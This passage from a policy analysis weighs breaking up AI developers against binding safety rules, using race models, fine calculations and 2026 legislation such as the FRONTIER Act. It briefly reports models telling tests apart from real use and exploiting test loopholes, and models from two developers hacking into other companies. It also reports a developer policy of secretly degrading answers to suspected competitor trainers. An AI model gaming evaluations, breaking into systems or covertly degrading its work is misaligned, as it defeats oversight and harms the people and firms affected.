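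The evidence on sanctions is more favourable to the critics, because two federal judges found that Google holds illegal monopolies and neither broke it up. Separation might make lesser penalties easier to use. If another company owned Gemini, a regulator could shut down the Gemini business without closing Google's cloud. But a regulator could also order Google to withdraw only Gemini, as long as engineers could remove it from Google's other products. Independent developers can also be hard to punish. By September 2026 investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and so many people and businesses use ChatGPT and Claude that suspending either would cause serious disruption.

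### What regulators can see

Outsiders have a harder time seeing what an AI developer is doing when it is part of a larger company. When Anthropic rents compute from Google, a contract records what it has promised to pay, and Anthropic's prospectus made some of the terms public. Google's own researchers need no such contract to use the same data centres. A regulator who wanted to know how much compute those researchers use for safety work would have to ask Google for internal records and trust that they were complete. Vertical separation would turn some of these internal decisions into transactions that a regulator could check with both sides.

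On the other hand, a regulator may find three large developers easier to supervise than ten small ones. Suppose it has 60 inspectors and needs five of them to understand each developer's systems. With three developers, 45 inspectors remain for testing, or 15 for each company. With ten developers, only ten inspectors remain, or one for each company. These numbers are invented, but any breakup that adds developers creates this problem, because each developer has its own models and security to inspect.

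A large conglomerate probably takes more than five people to understand, which makes the comparison less lopsided. A regulator with more developers to compare can also more easily notice when one tests far less than the rest. Separating a cloud business from a model business doesn't have to add developers, so it could give the regulator a clearer view without many more companies to inspect. The difficulty of supervising more companies is therefore mainly an argument against horizontal breakups.

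When Google bought DeepMind, a British AI company, in 2014, neither American nor European competition authorities examined the deal. Authorities often use revenue to decide which purchases to review, and a young AI company may have very little revenue even if its research is extremely valuable. In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. One proposal from the safety side of the debate is for regulators to review both the purchase and the merger and, if necessary, separate Google DeepMind from Google.

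The proposal to separate DeepMind from Google rests on concerns about national security, tax, Google's strength in AI research and DeepMind's handling of British patients' medical data. Its supporters can point to Britain's order that Meta sell Giphy, a library of animated images. But that order came within two years of Meta's purchase, while Google has owned DeepMind for more than twelve years. DeepMind's researchers, models and computer systems are now much harder to separate from the rest of the company.

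It is also unclear whether an independent DeepMind would make AI safer. Google would still have its chips, data and money, and could hire researchers to build a new laboratory. There would then be two frontier developers instead of one. DeepMind would lose Google's funding, and the proposal itself warns that research at Bell Labs declined after the US government broke up AT&T, the telephone company whose monopoly profits had paid for that research. DeepMind would also need an outside supplier of compute, most obviously Google.

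### Control over a rival's supplies

Suppose a developer delays a model by three months to test it more thoroughly. It loses some income during the delay but still has to pay for compute. If its compute supplier has a competing model, that supplier can refuse to provide more chips, raise the price when the contract ends, or promote its own assistant to the customers they share. The careful developer falls behind, and other developers learn that they can lose their place in the market by testing for longer.

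Meta provides the best-documented recent case of a company shutting out its rivals. It changed WhatsApp's terms so that other companies could no longer offer AI assistants there, which left users with only Meta's own. Meta later offered access for a fee, but the European Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to sustain. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while an investigation continued (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal and complained that the order let some of the world's largest companies use a paid service for free. In its full decision, the Commission also rejected Meta's claim that technical pressures justified the exclusion (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

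Corrigan gives an older example from internet search. Microsoft raised the price of access to its Bing search service shortly after announcing that it would add OpenAI's models to Bing. DuckDuckGo, a competitor that depended on that access, was about to release its own AI search feature.

Google's limits on Meta's use of Gemini in 2026 are weaker evidence. According to MarketScale, the limits delayed several of Meta's projects, but other Google customers faced similar restrictions. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Google was short of compute and was buying capacity from SpaceX. The episode shows that even a giant can depend heavily on a rival, but not that Google was trying to hold Meta back.

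No supplier in these cases cut off a frontier developer for being too careful, and Google's dealings with Anthropic suggest the opposite. In April 2026 Anthropic signed a large deal for more compute with Google and the chip designer Broadcom (Fields, *Anthropic signs massive deal with Google and Broadcom for more compute*, 2026). By May, Google's own AI researchers were having to queue for computing power (Bloomberg, *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing*, 2026). Google is both a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers, so it would lose money by cutting off Anthropic's compute. That protection could weaken if Google came to value a lead for Gemini more than the income.

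Independent developers can also restrict companies that depend on them, as Anthropic did when it cut off the coding tool Windsurf. Konwinski criticises another Anthropic policy, which could secretly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. This conflict of interest arises whenever a supplier competes with its customers, so separating clouds from models would address only some cases. Fair-access rules could also cover independent developers, and the WhatsApp order shows that a regulator can impose such rules without a breakup.

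Control of distribution could also affect the reward for arriving early, which matters a lot in Gan's model. A company with billions of users can release a new model to them immediately, while a company without an existing user base has to attract customers first. Taking that advantage away could reduce the reward but would not remove it, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months even though OpenAI had no earlier mass-market product.

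## The case that binding safety rules matter more than the number of firms

Breaking up Google would change who owns Gemini, but the new owner could still decide how long to test it. Some people would rather take that decision away from every developer by setting minimum safety standards in law, much as power companies must meet mandatory reliability standards whoever owns them. They expect ownership and the number of companies to matter much less once every developer must meet the same standards.

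Some developers want binding rules too. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing and said governments should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail. He wrote that laws that only require companies to publish information are not enough. Such proposals invite the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

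The main reason to bind every developer is that one careful developer achieves little alone. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only a little. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

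### How a floor removes the reward for skipping tests

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100 units, and full testing costs each of them 5. If both test or both skip testing, they split the market equally. If only one skips, it releases first and wins 70. Each untested model also does expected damage of 12 to each developer, for example because accidents turn customers against AI. A binding safety rule adds a fine of 20 for skipping the tests.

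| What the developers do | Profits without a floor | Profits with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 45 each | 45 each |
| One tests, the other skips | 13 for the tester, 58 for the other | 13 for the tester, 38 for the other |
| Both skip | 26 each | 6 each |

Without the floor, a developer earns 13 more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. So both skip it and earn 26, although they would earn 45 if both tested. With the fine, a developer earns 7 less by skipping testing, so both test and nobody pays the fine.

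This works only if the regulator catches enough offenders. With a fine of 20, it has to catch about two in three. If it catches half, the expected fine is 10, less than the 13 a developer gains by skipping, so both go back to skipping.

A binding testing rule also makes each additional developer less dangerous. Suppose an untested model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a tested one has a 2 percent chance. Going from three developers to six raises the total risk from 27 to 47 percent if nobody tests, but only from 6 to 11 percent if everybody does. Six developers with the rule are therefore safer than three without it. The number of developers still matters because testing does not remove all of the danger.

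### Standards, taxes and waiting periods

Qi, of the University of Michigan, examines several kinds of rule in a working paper marked preliminary and incomplete. In the paper's scenario, two firms each develop an AI model that becomes better and safer with time, though at a slowing rate. The first to release wins 70 percent of the market, and neither firm pays for harm to the public. In Qi's main example, the best time to release is 2.64 time units after the start, when the model has reached 93 percent of its possible quality. Because each firm fears being second, both release at 0.38, when their models have reached only 32 percent.

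A tax equal to the expected harm would delay the release to 0.78 and recover 54 percent of the lost social benefit. The tax would make firms care about the harm, but each would still want to be first. A minimum standard addresses this by barring firms from releasing a model until it is good enough. Qi writes that a tax and a minimum standard together achieve the best outcome, but also proves that the right standard achieves it alone. The tax would help only as a backstop to a standard set far too low, and the regulator would still need a good estimate of the harm to set the tax.

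Qi finds that without a standard, adding firms leads to earlier releases, although each new firm has a smaller effect than the last. Under the right standard, an extra rival could not bring the release forward. This supports the view that rules matter more than the number of firms, but the result depends on the assumption that longer development always makes a model safer. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot whose mistakes engineers can fix, but a frontier model may become more dangerous as further development makes it more capable.

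A mandatory waiting period can lower the quality of released models if firms have to freeze a finished model while they wait, because they then declare it finished earlier. In Qi's example, a wait of 0.19 leaves the release date at 0.38, but the released model has only 17 percent of its possible quality. The problem disappears if firms can keep improving the model while they wait, so a law that requires testing before release should let developers fix what the testers find.

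### What a floor leaves out

Binding safety rules cover only what regulators can measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model could therefore pass every required test and still have undetected dangerous capabilities.

Developers can also keep competing on anything the safety floor doesn't cover, especially speed. Gan calculates what would happen if a law forced three racing developers to spend more than their usual 5 percent of compute on safety.

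| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if a common rule also set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in safety work lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, and would lower it further if the developers did not speed up in response. Safety work leaves less danger to remove, so each month of waiting becomes less valuable, while the reward for finishing early stays the same. The developers therefore move compute from customers to capability research, and by Gan's formula they finish in about 16 months instead of 18. If audits make safety research more productive without requiring more of it, the developers also race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement.

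The developers in the model put a quarter of their compute into safety and the rest into capability, which leaves none for customers. No real company could do that for long, but it is possible in the model because Gan leaves out income earned during the race. Real developers would probably speed up less, so a floor might work better than the table suggests.

A rule on pace would do much more. The very low risks in the last column come from a race that lasts years longer, which governments might not accept. But even a common rule that could delay developers by at most 12 months would cut the risk to 47 percent without increasing the share of compute spent on safety. In this model, a year's delay for everyone achieves slightly more than five times as much safety work.

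A common pace would also make the number of developers less important, because extra rivals would no longer give anyone a reason to speed up, as they do when rules set only a minimum safety standard. Each additional developer would still be another possible source of accidents.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Regulators would have to know how each developer divides its compute, perhaps with help from the companies that supply it, and a developer that secretly sped up would gain on rivals that obeyed. None of the main laws and bills sets a pace, and the voluntary White House Accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't either.

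### The rules in December 2026

Existing and proposed rules differ in how much they require of developers. Under most of them, whether a model is covered depends on the number of calculations used to train it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Adversarial testing and incident reports for the largest models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
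| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (enacted in 2025; details from the bill that rewrites it) | The same thresholds as California | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
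| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports; audits and outside assessment in the higher tiers | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| White House testing framework | Companies that choose to take part | Giving the government models up to 30 days before release | None |

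The European rules come closest to a true safety minimum because they require developers to test their largest models. But Qi points out that European standards bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for the detailed technical standards companies need, and that a developer can release a model earlier in countries without such rules.

California's law requires disclosure but not testing to a common standard, and New York's is similar. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The state can fine it for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Two developers can both comply while doing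 very different amounts of safety work, and the more cautious one still falls behind.

The main federal proposal goes further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the group behind the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its duties increase in three steps, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

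- Every frontier developer would publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model, and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A large developer would also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an independent auditor every year. A developer is large if it and its affiliates have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
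- A very large developer would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation. This tier starts at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Each final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

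The outside assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to fixed technical standards because assessors can change their methods as the technology changes. But assessors could apply such a broad test differently, and each developer would choose its own assessor. The bill therefore requires assessors to be independent of the industry. The government could withdraw an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had approved turned out to be unsafe.

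The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's office names the California and New York laws as targets. Weak federal rules could therefore leave developers with fewer duties than future state laws would impose.

Congress has been slow to act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. An earlier, much stricter federal bill would have banned the release of a covered model unless the developer took part in Department of Energy testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day, Biometric Update reported in October 2025.

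For now, federal testing before release is voluntary. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 called for a testing framework, but the White House decided to share the details only with companies that might take part, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A developer that fears losing time to a rival can decline testing, and outsiders cannot check whether all participating developers face the same tests.

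### Penalties and enforcement

In the two-developer example, the floor worked because the expected fine exceeded the gain from skipping. Real fines look small by comparison. Google's cloud business takes in about $340 million a day, so New York's maximum fine of $3 million equals roughly 13 minutes of that revenue. The proposed federal fine of $1 million a day is about 0.3 percent of the business's daily revenue, although fines for multiple violations could add up.

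In Gan's three-developer case, finishing a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. For a developer worth $1 trillion, the same proportion would be more than $27 billion. Gan's numbers are illustrative, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that fines of a few million dollars are too small to determine how long a company tests. The maximum European fine is much larger, at $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in turnover.

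The power to stop a release is probably a stronger deterrent than any of these fines, because a developer gains little by finishing first if it cannot sell its model. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained this power on 2 August, along with the power to evaluate models and fine their providers. The federal bill's emergency orders would give the American government a similar power, but only for imminent catastrophic risks.

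Binding safety rules have rarely been enforced so far, so there is little evidence of how well enforcement works. Disclosure seems easier to get, since 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such work was still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues. The first big test of enforcement may come in Europe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then said that its own models had done something similar three times. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both developers as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers what happens during testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Act's requirements don't apply at some of the most dangerous moments in a model's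 development.

Forlini reports that in June 2026 the United States, without a safety law, used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned. So a government can act quickly against an independent developer when it wants to. But a one-off intervention does not create a rule that the developer's rivals know will apply to them too, and without one, each still has a reason to hurry.

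### Whether companies created by a breakup would still be covered

A breakup could move a developer below some of these thresholds. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both count a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Google's advertising income therefore counts as long as Gemini belongs to Google. If a breakup made Gemini's developer a separate company, only that company's own revenue would count.

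Suppose a separated model business earns $400 million a year. After a full calendar year of independence, it would fall below New York's $500 million threshold. It would still have to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but it would no longer have to maintain a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's fines for missing reports and false statements apply only to large developers, so the remaining duties would have little force.

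Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company would probably remain a large developer, because it would earn well over $50 million and would need to spend more than $1 billion on AI over three years to stay at the frontier. But its three-year revenue of $1.2 billion would be far below the $5 billion required for the highest tier, very large developers. A developer must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to enter that tier, so the company would avoid continuous outside assessment even if it spent $30 billion on AI. A developer that has just lost its parent's products is likely to have high spending and low revenue.

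The FRONTIER Act was originally part of a broader draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), set a lower bar for the top tier, based only on annual revenue of $500 million. It would have covered a company with $600 million in annual revenue, which the later bill's top tier would leave out. The draft would also have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the later bill gives every frontier developer some duties. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the new thresholds would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. That is reasonable for a startup, but a company split off from an AI giant might benefit too, even though it started with a frontier model.

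Whether the separated companies would pass the revenue tests depends on the breakup. An independent Gemini business probably would, because Google Search and Google's cloud customers would have to pay for its models. A separate owner of Amazon's Nova models might not, and a company formed from one part of a divided developer might not either. Forcing Google to sell its shares in Anthropic would make no difference, because Google does not control Anthropic and Google's revenue does not count towards Anthropic's total.

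The compute threshold raises another problem. Both texts define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold. A company that received a copy of Gemini in a breakup could argue that it is not a frontier developer because Google trained the model. That argument would become much weaker once the company updated the model, because both texts count the original training and later changes together toward the threshold. The federal bill's definitions contain no rule for successor companies and do not make clear whether a former parent's earlier revenue would count during the three-year period.

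A new company could also train its next model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because it had less compute or more efficient methods. Federal officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If efficient methods made smaller training runs dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

The European threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so a breakup would be much less likely to take a developer below it. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level from 12 developers, according to Qi. American lawmakers could close most of the gap by treating any company that receives a frontier model in a breakup as if it had trained the model, and by basing the higher tiers on AI spending alone.

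## Whether separation would change the number of frontier developers

A breakup makes the race more crowded only if it leaves more companies able to compete at the frontier, and most of the splits that campaigners propose would not do that directly. Seven large American companies train their own models, but Goldstein and Salib (2026), in their Minnesota Law Review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and perhaps xAI as realistic contenders for the best one. The distinction matters because a company that trails by a year puts less pressure on the leaders than one that could overtake them.

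### Four possible splits

| Split | All seven | The four leaders | What could change the count later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model business gets a different owner from its cloud and chips | 7 → 7 | 4 → 4 | The business fails, or Google builds another |
| Cloud companies have to leave the model business: new owners buy the units | 7 → 7 | 4 → 4 | Some units fail under their new owners |
| The same ban, but the units close | 7 → 3 or 4 | 4 → 2 or 3 | Their researchers start new companies |
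| Google has to sell its stake in Anthropic | 7 → 7 | 4 → 4 | Anthropic loses later investment |
| Google's model business becomes two competitors | 7 → 8 | 4 → 5 | One half fails |

If Google's model business became a separate company, the researchers, code and trained Gemini models would move together, so the number of frontier developers would initially stay the same. But unless the breakup order also barred Google from training new models, Google could build another laboratory, and the vertical separation would then have added a developer.

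A ban on cloud companies building models could leave the number of frontier developers unchanged or cut it sharply. If outside investors bought Gemini, Nova and Microsoft's models, there would still be seven developers. If those units found no buyer and closed, only Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic would remain, and the ban might also cover xAI because of its owner, SpaceX. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a SpaceX filing that records an agreement to supply Anthropic with capacity in two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. A business that rents out $15 billion of compute a year looks a lot like a cloud company. SpaceX could avoid the ban by ending the agreement, which either side can cancel, but Anthropic would then lose a supplier.

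The strictest version of this vertical separation could therefore remove more than half of the developers, including two of the four leaders. In Gan's race model, going from four developers to two lowers the risk of catastrophe from 81 to 53 percent. That probably overstates the benefit, because the model keeps each developer's compute the same. But the remaining developers would rent the data centres that the closed units had used, and so develop AI faster.

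A forced sale of Google's stake in Anthropic would not change the number of frontier developers. Anthropic would keep the money Google has already paid and could lose only what Google has promised for later. Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. Amazon promised up to $25 billion more that month as part of a package with Anthropic's long-term cloud contract, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon might offer less generous terms for compute in future if it could no longer own shares in Anthropic.

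Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but such shares generally become voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors who bought Google's shares might press for quicker returns, but they could not take control of the company, because the founders would keep 50.1 percent of the votes and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board.

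Dividing one developer into two is the only one of these splits that immediately adds a competitor. Each half would have half the compute but could still compete. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so half the compute gives 71 percent of the speed. Under Gan's formulas, a half-sized developer that divides its compute in the usual way finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. Against two full-sized rivals, each half would have about a 21 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, and each rival about 29 percent.

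The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues has a fixed pool of resources, which resembles cutting Google's model business in two. Gan's model adds developers that each have their own compute, which resembles new companies entering the market. Neither result applies if Gemini only changes owners. Gan's increase from 75 to 81 percent counts against a vertical separation only if the separation would bring in a fourth developer. Even then, a new developer that rents chips OpenAI would otherwise have used takes its compute from the existing pool. While compute is scarce, entry may therefore resemble a horizontal breakup more than Gan's calculation implies.

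### Whether new developers would enter

Supporters of vertical separation hope for a neutral compute layer, in which suppliers own no frontier developer and serve all developers on the same terms. A new company could then rent chips as cheaply as Gemini's researchers do. The number of new developers would depend on the other barriers to entry.

Some legal scholars think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question costs little, so the largest company can spread its training costs over the most customers. Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, compared with about $5 billion a year to serve ChatGPT's users and more than $13 billion in OpenAI revenue in 2025.

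Followers can also catch up cheaply. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion model costs about $350 million to match after a year and $125 million after two. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and DeepSeek later trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research. A newcomer also doesn't need a huge number of users to supply training data, because models now improve mainly through training on problems with answers that a computer can check.

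The history of the industry supports Goldstein and Salib up to a point. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computers than any startup. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, but with money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google itself. They answer that new ventures always get capital from earlier successes, and that these investors do not control the companies. That is a fair reply to the charge of monopoly, but a breakup that barred cloud and chip companies from owning stakes in developers would close one of the main routes by which new developers have entered.

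The essay's cost figures are also out of date. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments alone at roughly $800 billion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That is nearly $3 for every $1 spent on serving them, whereas the essay puts the cost of training at a fifth of the cost of serving users. Some of the 73 percent may have gone to serving free users or the company's own staff, but the figure still suggests that staying at the frontier costs much more than the essay assumes and that few newcomers could afford it.

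A company that can cheaply match last spring's best model competes for customers without being a frontier developer. It still puts pressure on the leaders, because if followers are six months behind, a leader that pauses for six months loses its lead. Goldstein and Salib describe this pressure as healthy and suggest that about four leading firms may be close to ideal, with enough competition to keep them innovating and enough profit to reward them for it. Someone who thinks the leaders are already moving too fast can agree that competition has these effects but consider them bad.

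The essay deliberately covers only the market for models, so it does not settle whether to separate clouds from models. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. They add that the effects of vertical integration are hard to predict. Google, for example, became a competitor to Nvidia by making its own chips.

Equal terms would not by themselves increase the supply of chips. Gan notes that Anthropic told investors demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. Large developers have also reserved much of the future supply through long contracts. A separate cloud company that honoured those contracts could have little capacity left for startups. It might also give its biggest customers a discount unless the law forbade it. Separation would probably be more helpful to new developers once supply had caught up with demand.

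### Which developers could survive without a parent

Anthropic is the best evidence that a frontier developer can survive without a parent company. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026, still held $131 billion in cash, and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. But its cash would cover only about a sixth of its compute commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that its customers can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would sharply reduce its margins. A developer spun off from a large company would have the same problem and, unless the court made the parent provide cash, would lack Anthropic's reserves.

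xAI would be more exposed. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.35 billion in 2025, and Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, as effectively subsidising it. Starlink cannot have paid for all of it, though. Its operating income that year was $4.4 billion, according to the investor Tunguz, while the AI business also had $12.7 billion of capital spending. SpaceX bought xAI only in February 2026, so xAI made those losses while it was still a separate company. Investors will evidently fund a developer that loses billions and has no profitable parent, at least for a while.

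Costs have grown since then. In the first quarter of 2026 the AI business lost another $2.5 billion and took $7.72 billion of capital spending, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. A separate xAI would also lose the rent from the data centres if SpaceX kept them. The Anthropic agreement is worth $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate, about half of the AI income SpaceX reported for the third quarter.

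Gemini's developer would be in a stronger position because it would have Google as a large customer. The outlook for Nova is worse, since Amazon already sells Claude through its cloud and could stop paying for Nova. But Nova's closure would probably change the race little, because Nova is not among the leaders. The closure of xAI or Gemini would matter much more.

### Compute prices and safety spending

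Separation would change what the surviving developers pay for compute. A company with its own data centres can provide compute to its researchers at cost. A separate supplier would add a profit margin, so Gemini's developer would probably pay more. OpenAI and Anthropic might pay less, because a supplier with no model of its own gains nothing by hindering them.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what such changes do to safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Performance p and safety s are

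p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety, respectively, improve with more compute. θ measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 4 means a developer is four times as likely to avoid a disaster as to cause one.

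Cheaper compute lets a developer buy more for both safety and capability. If the developer multiplies both amounts by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Among identical developers, cheaper compute therefore makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1. If a developer with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster doubles both amounts, its chance rises to 83 percent at θ = 0.5. At θ = 1.5 it falls to 77 percent, because the extra capability creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

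The value of θ is uncertain. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they got larger. But teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests may be much easier than controlling a system that is more capable than its testers, so θ could be higher for the models people worry about most.

An integrated company in effect gives its own laboratory a discount on compute that rivals do not get. In the model, a small discount for one developer can make disaster more likely, since much of the extra compute goes into performance. A huge discount makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. Google's advantage is evidently not that large, since OpenAI and Anthropic still compete with it at the frontier, so this result is not a good argument for leaving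 Google whole. The result also assumes that the prize stays the same however capable the winning AI is, whereas real customers pay more for a better one.

Equal prices would tend to bring developers closer together. When θ is low, this helps because a developer that has fallen behind no longer needs to cut corners to catch up. When θ is high, close rivals cut corners to compete with each other, and it is safer to give a discount to the more productive developer than to the weaker one. At still higher values, it is best to give neither a discount.

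If Google charged Anthropic less because it owned part of the company, a forced sale might end the discount. This would not necessarily reduce safety, even if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. In the model, helping a developer that takes safety only somewhat more seriously than its rivals often increases the danger, because the rivals respond by taking less care. Helping the careful developer is clearly better only when its rivals think safety is very easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

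Jensen and colleagues tested these results on many numerical cases but did not prove them in general. They also kept the number of developers fixed, so their model can show how a higher price affects the safety spending of companies that stay in the race, but not whether it would drive some companies out.

### Few developers that do not own their suppliers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in the essay *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* that slowing AI down is easiest when there are few developers and they do not own their suppliers. With few or no competitors, a careful leader can take its time, and people are less likely to believe they are in a race. A leader that does not own its suppliers also depends on companies that can object.

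The essay describes a hypothetical industry with one company at each of five stages: making chips, writing operating systems, collecting data, training models and fine-tuning them. If any one of the five became alarmed, it could make progress harder for the rest, though not stop it completely, because they would have no other supplier at that stage. But if a single careless company owned all five stages, other private companies could do little to restrain it. AI Impacts observes that antitrust law usually takes the opposite approach, accepting vertical mergers more readily than mergers between competitors.

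By this standard, closing the cloud companies' model units is the most attractive split, because it reduces the number of developers and separates them from their suppliers. Moving Gemini to a new owner would separate it from its supplier but would not reduce the number of developers. Splitting Gemini in two while Google keeps the chips and one half would be worse than doing nothing.

The argument depends on each stage having only one company, or very few. Anthropic has several suppliers, as Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* notes, so a refusal by one would set it back but not stop it. Many critics of the giants want separate suppliers that also compete with one another. That competition would make it easier for new developers to enter and harder for any one supplier to slow a reckless developer.

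### Evidence that would settle the number of survivors

Public accounts do not yet show how many developers would survive a vertical separation. The most useful evidence would be accounts that treat each model business as a separate company, recording compute at its market price and counting as revenue what the parent company would pay for the models its products use. SpaceX comes closest to publishing such figures, but its AI results combine xAI with advertising on the social network X and rent from data centres. An authority could demand such accounts before ordering a split.

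The authority could also invite bids for Nova. If several outside investors bid and were willing to fund its next model, the number of developers would probably stay the same. If only OpenAI and Anthropic bid, a sale would reduce it. Bids would depend on whether the new owner could keep using the unit's compute, at what price and for how long, so the authority would have to settle those terms first.

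The best measure of new entrants' prospects is how closely developers with much less compute can follow the leaders. If they stay about six months behind while training costs keep falling, a Gemini business half its current size or a well-funded startup has a good chance of surviving. If the gap widens even when smaller developers can rent chips on equal terms, cloud ownership was not the main obstacle, and separation would add few developers.

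## Whether high profits make firms more careful

A Gemini business that survived separation from Google would have less money behind it, and some economists would expect it to take more risks as a result. Their argument, which comes from banking, is that a firm expecting large future profits has a reason to be careful, because it would lose them if a disaster made it fail or lose its licence to operate. Economists call these future profits the firm's franchise value or charter value. If the argument is right, a breakup that made developers less profitable could also make them less careful, even if the number of developers stayed the same.

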